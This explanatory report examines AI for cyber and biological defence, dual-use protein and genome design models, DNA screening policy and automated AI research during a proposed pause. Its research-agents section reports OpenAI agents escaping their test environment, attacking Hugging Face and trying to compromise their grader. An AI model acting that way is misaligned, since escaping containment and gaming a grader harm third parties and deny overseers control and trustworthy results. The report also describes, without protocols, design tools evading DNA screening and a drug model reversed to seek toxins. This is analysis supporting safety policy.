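When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its main example was a 17-year-old flaw the model had found in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Like Heartbleed, the flaw came from a missing length check. The security company AISLE, which had been finding flaws with other AI models since 2025, gave the faulty function to eight small or cheap models. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that success depends more on the system around the model than on the model.

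None of the eight models was specialised for security, so AISLE's result mainly supports building specialised software around existing general models. The models also did much worse on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and only one explained it fully.

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part itself by picking out the function. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities* compared the test to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Fort had acknowledged this limit in his original post. He wrote that some prompts also contained hints, and that the models would do no better in a search without help.

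Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave three leading commercial models and two open ones the whole file containing each of two flaws, and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability. None fully identified either flaw. When Semgrep showed them only the faulty FreeBSD function, all three commercial models recognised the problem every time, which suggests that large models, too, needed help finding the right place.

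Fort's reply was to build a scanner that needed no such help. It works in three steps:

1. A model summarises each file, noting what it does and where outside data enters.
2. The model uses this summary to look for flaws in the file.
3. The model examines each suspected flaw several more times, with searches of the rest of the program, before a final decision on whether to report it.

In *System Over Model*, Fort describes running the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. He used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, which often failed to format its answers as instructed. After ten hours the scanner had reported hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. The experiments cost less than $100 in total. Fort concedes that such a simple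 scanner would miss many of the flaws AISLE had found with its full system.

Semgrep and AISLE both tested GPT-5.4 on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. In Semgrep's test, the model named the right function as its main finding in two of eight attempts. With AISLE's scanner, it found the flaw in all three attempts. The scanner may account for much of the better result, but AISLE also counted an attempt as a success if the flaw appeared anywhere among the findings, and it wrote its instructions with memory errors in mind.

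### Telling real flaws from false alarms

Two days after publishing its first test, AISLE added a harder one, because someone had noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched code. AISLE gave the patched function to six models, three times each. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 attempts, and a tool with that many false alarms would waste a great deal of maintainers' time.

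The scanner's repeated checks reduced this problem, but at a cost. Three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, took part in both of AISLE's tests. Their combined results were:

| Test | Found the flaw before the patch | Correctly dismissed it after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One function, one question | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Whole file, with repeated checks | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

With the scanner, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed the flaw more often. The tests differed in difficulty, since a whole file is harder to search than one function. The scoring also didn't penalise the scanner for reporting a different, nonexistent flaw in the patched file.

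*System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside replication by clearbluejar, a researcher who teaches a course on AI security tools. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card. With Google's Gemma 4, the scanner reported 30 flaws, only one of which was real. It missed the famous flaw in that run but found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file, so the first miss was bad luck. The researcher then added a check on whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate test, the check kept the famous flaw every time.

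In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws. Anthropic's partners had found many more flaws with Mythos, but they had also spent far more on looking. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

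AISLE's record suggests that defenders can find serious flaws without the newest models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. AISLE also claims that it and Anthropic each found three officially catalogued flaws in FreeBSD in the same release cycle. These counts depend on how hard each company looked, so they are a poor measure of the models' abilities.

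Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. It raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. This makes defensive AI harder to separate from offensive AI, because the model's skill at attack directly improves its defence. A defence-only tool would have to rely on weaker checks, such as crashing the program or working out whether outsiders can reach the faulty code.

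### Models trained for security

Most published comparisons of security models with general ones come from the security models' own developers. Cisco's reasoning version of Foundation-Sec is one of the smallest, with 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues compared it with 18 other models, including some from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It had the highest score, 75.3 per cent, at matching descriptions of flaws to categories in MITRE's catalogue. On a test of general knowledge about cyber threats, it did about as well as a Llama model nine times its size. It scored only 41.1 per cent on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

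*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) compares a Foundation-Sec model with a general model from DeepSeek on records of a break-in. Both correctly identified the outside computer controlling the attack. But Foundation-Sec cited less of the evidence, and its answers were so inconsistently formatted that the researchers had to check them by hand. Inconsistent formatting would be a nuisance in an automated system that passes each answer to another program.

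*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (October 2025) introduces CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. It reports that the largest beat GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Sec-Gemini at investigating threats, and that the smallest came second. Sec-Gemini did best on knowledge of threats. GPT-5 had come out two months before the paper, so the OpenAI models it names were no longer the company's best.

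Nie and colleagues, who are academics, claim that VulnLLM-R found flaws better than much larger commercial models. Their system also found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects. In May 2026 the company SuperIntel used test data from this work to compare its own defence model with newer general ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, report that SuperIntel's model had the best overall score and the fewest false alarms. The rates they give imply these counts for it and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general model that found the most flaws:

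| Model | Flaws found, out of 78 | False alarms, out of 72 sound functions |
|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel's defence model | 66 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |

The defence model missed six more flaws than Sonnet but raised 24 fewer false alarms. Most maintainers would probably accept that trade. However, about half of the functions in this test had flaws, a far larger share than in real programs. If only 10 functions in 10,000 were flawed, the defence model would, at the same rates, find eight or nine of them and raise about 970 false alarms, while Sonnet would find about nine and raise about 4,300. Neither would be much use without software to filter its findings.

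SuperIntel also made an attack model from the same open model with 80 billion parameters. Dahiya and colleagues argue that one model can't do both jobs well, because a defender has to be cautious to avoid false alarms and an attacker has to be bold. But if the same base model can become either one with different training, a government that exempted the defence model would leave attackers most of what they need, even though the finished models are separate.

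In another of SuperIntel's tests, general models looked for 118 known flaws in five web applications without seeing the code. They found 4 to 8 per cent on their own and 10 to 19 per cent with extra tools. Software that led a model through professional testers' methods found more than half of the flaws in each category. The software worked with Claude and Gemini as well as with SuperIntel's attack model, but GPT-5.4 kept refusing to continue. General models can therefore lose such comparisons because of their safeguards, even when they have the skill.

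Small models are likely to have more trouble with long tasks. The Astra models that broke into AISI's hardened network were general models that OpenAI had not specialised for cyber work. AISI also found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, was about four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack. AISI considers the long-task result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Responding to a break-in is also a long task, so a small defensive model might struggle with it too.

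### Biology

Specialised models have a more secure lead in biology, where much of the data isn't written in human language. AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures and the sequences of related proteins, can predict a new protein's shape far better than a chatbot can. Evo 2, which learned from DNA rather than text, can estimate which mutations are likely to be harmful.

General models do better when the work depends on reading, explaining and judging what went wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own areas. A protein model can't take such a test. Defenders developing a vaccine would want advice on practical laboratory problems, though a high score doesn't prove that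 a model would be equally helpful in the laboratory.

People can also have a general model operate the specialised ones. In the Virtual Lab, a Stanford-led project, AI agents based on GPT-4o planned how to design nanobodies (small fragments of antibodies) against newer variants of the Covid-19 virus. The agents chose tools that included AlphaFold and a protein language model called ESM, and wrote code to run them. The researchers tested 92 of the designs in the laboratory and found two especially promising. If a pause began now, biologists would still have general models much better at this job than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and the specialised tools could keep improving.

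### Earlier specialised models

Specialised language models have often lost their lead to general ones quickly. In March 2023 Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on financial documents and general text. Dahiya and colleagues cite it as evidence that specialisation works. But within months other researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, did better on several of the same tasks. In medicine, Google tuned a general model to make Med-PaLM 2, which did very well on questions like those in American medical licensing exams. Later in 2023 Microsoft researchers got a higher score from GPT-4 just by changing how they prompted it.

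This pattern has only partly held since then. Small security models beat general models on some narrow tests, but often those general models have already been replaced or soon will be. In biology, general models have learned to use tools like AlphaFold but have not made them unnecessary. BloombergGPT lost its lead to a much larger general model of the kind a frontier pause would forbid, so a pause would also stop specialised models from being overtaken in this way.

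### Which defensive tasks need general models

Narrow models do best at jobs with a fixed question and plenty of training examples, such as detecting threats in network traffic. Guo and colleagues describe models trained on traffic or compiled programs that do this better than older machine-learning methods. Narrow models have more trouble with jobs that involve many steps, several kinds of evidence or a judgement about what a program's users want.

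| Defensive task | Is a narrow model enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware and suspicious traffic | Usually | The question stays the same, though the model needs new examples as attacks change |
| Sorting reported flaws by type | Yes | Cisco's small model beat much larger ones |
| Predicting protein structures and the effects of mutations | Yes | General models lack the specialised training |
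| Flagging suspicious code | Partly | Small models find many simple flaws but raise many false alarms |
| Deciding which flaws are real and urgent | No | The best models check by writing exploits |
| Repairing large programs | No | The model has to understand what the rest of the program should do |
| Responding to a break-in | Probably not | The work takes many steps and draws on many sources |
| Solving problems in the laboratory | No | The model has to understand a description of what went wrong |

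During a pause, defenders could still use existing general models, with better software around them, for the jobs in the lower half of the table. But a hospital that needed a more capable model to repair its old software safely would have to wait until the pause ended.

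## Biological and chemical design models: narrow but dual-use

A pause on frontier AI would let developers keep improving many of the best biology models, because those models aren't general-purpose. Many supporters of a pause are most afraid of AI taking power from people. These models can't do that, but they might help someone make a poison or start an epidemic.

### Why a model that avoids harm can also seek it

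Biological and chemical design models do two main jobs. Predictors estimate a property of a molecule, protein or genome, such as how tightly it will bind to a target, and generators propose new ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Nearly half of all the models are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, which include most drugs.

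| What the model does | How a defender might use it | How an attacker might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how toxic a molecule is | Dropping dangerous drug candidates early | Looking for poisons |
| Redesigns a protein while trying to preserve what it does | Making a treatment more stable | Disguising a toxin from screening software |
| Predicts how mutations change a virus | Choosing which variants a vaccine should cover | Looking for variants that escape immunity |
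| Generates whole genomes | Designing viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria | Designing harmful viruses, if models become good enough |

Drug developers often combine a generator with predictors, which score each proposed molecule. In its simplest form, the score might be:

score = predicted benefit − *w* × predicted harm

The user chooses the weight *w*. Suppose one molecule has a predicted benefit of 8 and a predicted harm of 1, and another has a benefit of 7 and a harm of 9. If *w* is 2, the first scores 6 and the second −11, so the program ranks the first higher. If *w* is −2, they score 10 and 25, so it ranks the second higher. The predictor is the same in both cases, so making it more accurate improves the search for poisons as well as drugs.

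A developer might partly separate the two uses by training a toxicity predictor to give only a pass or a fail. A drug company could still discard every compound that failed, but someone who wanted a poison would learn much less about which compounds were most toxic. This wouldn't work for health officials deciding which of fifty new variants to worry about most, because they need a ranking.

### A drug model set to prefer toxicity

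*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how scientists at a small American drug company ran such a search in the harmful direction. The company's model normally penalised toxicity, but to prepare for a security conference they set it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, which suggests that the model's predictions had some value.

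The scientists made none of the molecules. A high score is only a prediction and includes no instructions for making the substance, storing it or using it as a weapon. Someone who wanted a chemical weapon could also use an existing one, so it is unclear how much a new one would add to the danger. Poisons also don't spread from person to person. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by an American expert committee, found that existing tools could design toxins but that the harm would probably stay local.

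Even so, the experiment clearly shows that a narrow model isn't necessarily safe. This one could do almost nothing except propose and score molecules, and its owners made it dangerous by changing what they asked it for.

### The viruses left out of Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2, the genome model that would have exceeded the MIRI draft's compute limit, tried to make it safer by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) from its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that this left Evo 2 poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. The protein model ESM3 also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers excluded viral proteins.

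However, anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of one virus would escape immunity.

The retrained model made better predictions than a model that had been poor at the task, but these findings don't show that it could design a dangerous virus. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of the field by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases unlike their training data.

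O'Brien and colleagues thought that attackers trying to retrain a filtered language model would struggle most to find good data. Good data may be easier to find for genome models, because biologists have already published many viral genomes. Meanwhile, the exclusion made the original Evo 2 less useful to anyone studying human viruses to develop treatments.

### AI-designed bacteriophages

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a September 2025 preprint, King, Driscoll and colleagues report using Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. When they built and tested the designs, 16 produced working phages. They describe these as the first viable phage genomes designed with a generative model. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

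Phages don't infect people, and their genomes are much smaller than those of many human viruses. The researchers also started from a known phage, and most of the designs they tested failed. Evo 2 had learned from phage genomes, so its success with phages doesn't show that it could do the same for the viruses its developers excluded from the training data.

But the result came only six months after the National Academies committee concluded that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. The committee also knew of no dataset that could train such a tool. It thought existing tools might model a few specific features related to disease severity, but that scarce data and complex interactions would keep them from doing much more. Its conclusion may still hold, depending on whether a design based on a known phage counts as "from scratch".

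The committee expected its assessment to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which governments watch for particular datasets and abilities and respond when they appear. One example was a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. A few successes among many failures may not count as predictable generation, but they seem reason enough to begin the assessment the committee wanted.

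### Design tools against DNA screening

Someone with a dangerous design still has to make it. Many researchers order DNA from companies, which check whether an order resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. Protein design tools can weaken this check by producing a protein that looks different but may work the same way.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA companies to test whether screening software detects altered versions of proteins of concern. They produced the variants with open-source design software, and thousands went undetected. The team then developed and deployed patches, which they report greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

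That qualification leaves out variants that seemed less likely to work, though some of them might. The study also started from proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting harmful proteins that don't exist yet is a significant future challenge.

To find the gap, the researchers had to use a design tool as an attacker would, much as the Air Force officers did with Multics. This matters for the debate over exemptions because a law that allowed AI for screening but banned the design of evasive proteins would have prevented the test that led to the patches. However, the finished screening software is much more specific to defense than the design tools, because it doesn't design anything.

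### What a design doesn't provide

An AI model can write a software exploit and run it, but a biological design has to be made physically before it can infect anyone. Somebody has to obtain the materials, build it and test it, and many designs fail. The National Academies committee thought AI had so far contributed most to ideas and design, and that AI tools did not necessarily make physical production easier.

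The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work supports some caution about the danger from beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in 2025 to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

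| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further in each task, even when they didn't finish.

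The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show the correct hand movements.

But the trial tested general models, and newer ones are more capable. It also provides little evidence about what a narrow design model adds. A design model proposes what to make without explaining how, so a beginner could do even less with it than with a general model, but a skilled biologist wouldn't need the explanation. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* draws this distinction, arguing that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible instead of making attacks easier for beginners. A trial of students learning to grow cells can't measure the first effect.

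Laboratory work may also become less of an obstacle. NTI describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Such laboratories could still handle only certain kinds of work, but NTI's experts think that models able to design, test and learn in a continuous cycle could emerge within two to five years. Such models might remove much of the need for expertise that now limits attackers.

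General AI agents that operate narrow tools, as the Virtual Lab's did, may also reduce the expertise people need to use those tools, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group. A pause that judges each model separately could miss this risk, because an existing general model and a new narrow one might both be legal but more dangerous together.

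### How many models have safeguards

Few biological models have safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of the frontier language models in its database, but for only 1.4 per cent of the other models, which implies about 17 of nearly 1,200 biological models. Around six of those were trained on filtered data. An earlier Epoch AI survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 models, though the most capable models tended to have more.

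Most of these models may not need safeguards, so the lack of them is less alarming than it sounds. Restricting a program that designs enzymes for washing powder, for example, would not make anyone safer. A count of the dangerous models without safeguards would be more useful, but *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that a catalogue may not show what a model makes possible.

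The best attempt so far is the Global Risk Index, made by RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 57 leading tools and marked 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should assess them individually. Figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply that eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. But the ratings depended on accessibility as well as capability, so open tools were more likely to be marked Red.

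A frontier pause would mostly not restrain these models, so it would do little to make up for their missing safeguards. Where Epoch AI could estimate their training compute, it ranged from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, so nearly all of them would fall below the MIRI draft's upper limit. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds biological models back more than a shortage of computing power does. Restraining them would therefore require controlling something other than computing power.

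### Controlling dangerous data

If data are the bottleneck, governments could restrict the most dangerous kinds. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data linking changes in potentially pandemic viruses to greater spread, severity or ability to evade immunity. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply only to new data.

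Researchers would send their code to secure computing facilities that hold the data from the upper levels, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Models trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the facilities. This could work for a university team that needs one set of predictions, but a vaccine company might find it much harder to use a model it can't run on its own computers. Small laboratories would need subsidised access because the facilities are expensive.

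Data controls would particularly hinder work on preparing for pandemics. To design a better vaccine, a developer needs the same data that show how a virus might escape an existing one. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly. By then, however, defenders might have lost years in which they could have trained models on those data. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because American committees that control access to genetic data can take months to decide.

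The National Academies committee wanted the American government to fund more biological datasets and make them public, because the shortage of data also holds back treatments. This is compatible with Bloomfield's proposed restrictions if they stay narrow, but both proposals would cover a dataset on how viruses become more severe.

The controls might also fail. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs detailed laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous things. They admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that their levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since data cross borders easily.

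### Managing access to models

Developers can also keep a model's parameters private and let people use it through a website or an approved account. NTI gives the example of GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers to vetted organisations for biology and drug discovery. Pharmaceutical companies often keep their own tools and data private anyway. In Axios's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, although she thinks most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed.

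Closing academic models would make it harder for biologists to adapt them. Epoch AI found that developers had built 253 of the models in its database by training an existing one further. Of those, 58 started from Meta's ESM-2, an open family of protein models. If Meta had offered ESM-2 only through a website, many of these developers would have had to start from scratch or persuade the company to train a special version for them. A company would probably have little commercial reason to do that for a laboratory working on a neglected disease.

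Restrictions already get in the way of harmless work. People interviewed for NTI's review complained that the safeguards on general models often blocked such work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) mentions an Anthropic report on people who had evaded the company's biological safeguards, including some meant to exclude users in certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. Some may have wanted to do legitimate research that the rules blocked, but the safeguards also failed to stop them.

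Managed access works best for a model that nobody has published yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even then, AI agents may learn to approximate restricted tools using published papers and open software. Keeping a model private also gives outsiders less chance to find out what it can do.

### Screening DNA orders

Nucleic acid synthesis screening intervenes when someone tries to physically produce a design, without restricting the models or data. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in signing an open letter that called for Congress to make screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise the letter and describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

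On 5 November the White House issued a policy to screen some purchases of synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people who receive federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders and customers, and report suspicious orders. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory must also refuse unauthorised jobs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but private buyers who receive no federal money are exempt, and NTI wants Congress to include them.

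According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy puts these duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. A separate American policy from July 2026 restricts some dangerous experiments but generally doesn't prohibit purely computational work. A university could therefore keep improving a protein model without anyone's permission and would face the checks only when it ordered DNA.

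This burden falls unevenly, because most biologists never order anything that resembles a dangerous pathogen, while people developing vaccines and diagnostic tests for such pathogens have to. During an outbreak, waiting a few extra days for an order could hold up their work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, therefore lists low cost and little friction for legitimate customers among its goals for 2030.

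Their other goals include having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and customers, and having 90 per cent correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Monrad and colleagues also want policies to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might fail to catch a dangerous order. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to know how well screening works.

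American rules can't cover every DNA supplier. About 34 per cent are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which argues that the two governments should discuss screening in their talks on AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards anyway if selling in the United States requires it.

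Better design models will also make screening harder. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a protein that does the same job with an unfamiliar sequence. NTI reports that current proposals therefore favour checking what a sequence is likely to do. This requires good predictors of harmful function, which attackers would also want. The predictors would be safer kept inside the screening companies than published, but independent researchers would then find it harder to look for gaps the way Wittmann's team did.

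DNA screening wouldn't stop someone from making most of the molecules in Urbina's experiment, because chemists don't need to order DNA to make them. Stopping that person would depend on controlling ingredients and equipment that drug companies also need.

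## Research agents for safety and defence, and the automation of AI research

A biological design has to go through a laboratory before it can hurt anyone, which gives governments a place to check it. AI research has no comparable stage. A research agent that finds a better way to train models can write the code and start the training in the same data centre. It can do the same with a way to make models more honest, and many people who want to slow AI down would like work on honesty to continue.

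They want agents to do it partly because there are too few people. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, thinks automating their work would help a lot, though even automated researchers would need time. A slowdown could provide that time. But agents that can automate alignment research might also automate the research that the slowdown was meant to delay.

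### Two experiments, step by step

Suppose one agent has to make a chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and another agent running on the same model has to make it better at programming.

| Step | Reducing sycophancy | Improving programming | How much differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Papers on flattery and on training methods | Papers on code and on training methods | Some of the papers |
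| Forming a hypothesis | The chatbot will flatter less if it studies conversations in which an assistant corrects a user | The chatbot will program better if it studies programs with their bugs corrected | Nearly everything |
| Preparing data | Writing and filtering thousands of conversations | Writing and filtering thousands of programs | The content |
| Writing training code | Loading the model and data, adjusting the parameters, saving the result | The same | Nothing |
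| Running it | Using chips for some hours and restarting after crashes | The same | Nothing |
| Analysing results | Measuring flattery and checking that general ability hasn't fallen | Measuring programming and checking that other abilities haven't fallen | The score that counts |

In the simplest version, both experiments train the chatbot by lowering the same quantity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

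*N* is the number of tokens in the training examples, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The formula is the same for flattery and for code, so what the chatbot learns depends on the examples. If the agents try several methods, the first agent keeps the one that reduces flattery most without much loss of general ability, and the second keeps the one with the best programming score. Someone could turn the first agent into the second by replacing the examples and the score, much as the drug company in 2022 turned a search for medicines into a search for poisons.

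The experiments differ most in how easy it is to tell whether they worked. A program either passes its tests or fails them. For flattery, researchers first have to decide what counts as flattery, because a chatbot that disagreed with everything would do well on a crude test. Other alignment questions are harder still, such as whether a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

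Defence research often doesn't involve training a model. An agent might search a company's network for badly configured servers, or write a Lean proof for an encryption library. Neither task produces a better AI model, although machine-checked proofs could later be used to train one.

### What research agents have achieved

Agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an August study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the ten failures studied, including deception, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark withheld from the agents, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

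In the study, 28 experienced human researchers also devised methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But the people had at most eight hours and produced one-shot methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could do with a month and repeated trials. Another limitation is that researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

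An agent working to improve a score may cheat. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to agreements on slowing AI, describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Keeping one benchmark hidden, as the Anthropic Fellows study did, offers some protection against an agent that only learns to pass the known tests, but less against one that breaks into the grader.

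Agents did much worse on questions that had no ready-made score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), published in July, describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tries to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on their own answer might undervalue a different one.

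This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to automate only safety research. Agents are good at the steps the two experiments share, which are writing and running code. They are weaker at the open-ended parts of research, which include much of what distinguishes alignment research. Capability research may also offer more tasks with clear scores, in which case agents would speed it up more than safety research.

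*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how research agents could mislead people through honest mistakes rather than sabotage. Many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so agents might produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The developers would then go ahead with misplaced confidence. A capability researcher who makes a serious mistake is more likely to find out, because the next model scores badly.

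AI is already speeding up its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

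Anthropic reported in September that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure doesn't measure the speed of research, because Claude might lead many small projects that matter little to the next model.

### When a safety score measures ability

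A model can also get a better safety score by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests into one capability score, then measured how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. Several benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others did not, and on WMDP more capable models looked more dangerous because they knew more.

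If a government rewarded companies for raising TruthfulQA scores, they could earn the reward by building a more capable model. The Anthropic Fellows agents had the stricter task of reducing deception and other failures while keeping general ability about the same. Their success is evidence that a research project can improve safety without making the model it works on much more capable. It doesn't show that the *agents* are useful only for safety, since they could run the programming experiment next.

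### A waiting period with an exemption for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed pre-training by six weeks. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic said that no safety incident had prompted the postponement. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, though Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

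Postponing a training run does little to stop people from discovering better ways to train. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". Improvements accumulate while the run is on hold, and capability may jump when training resumes. Someone could also steal the improvements before then.

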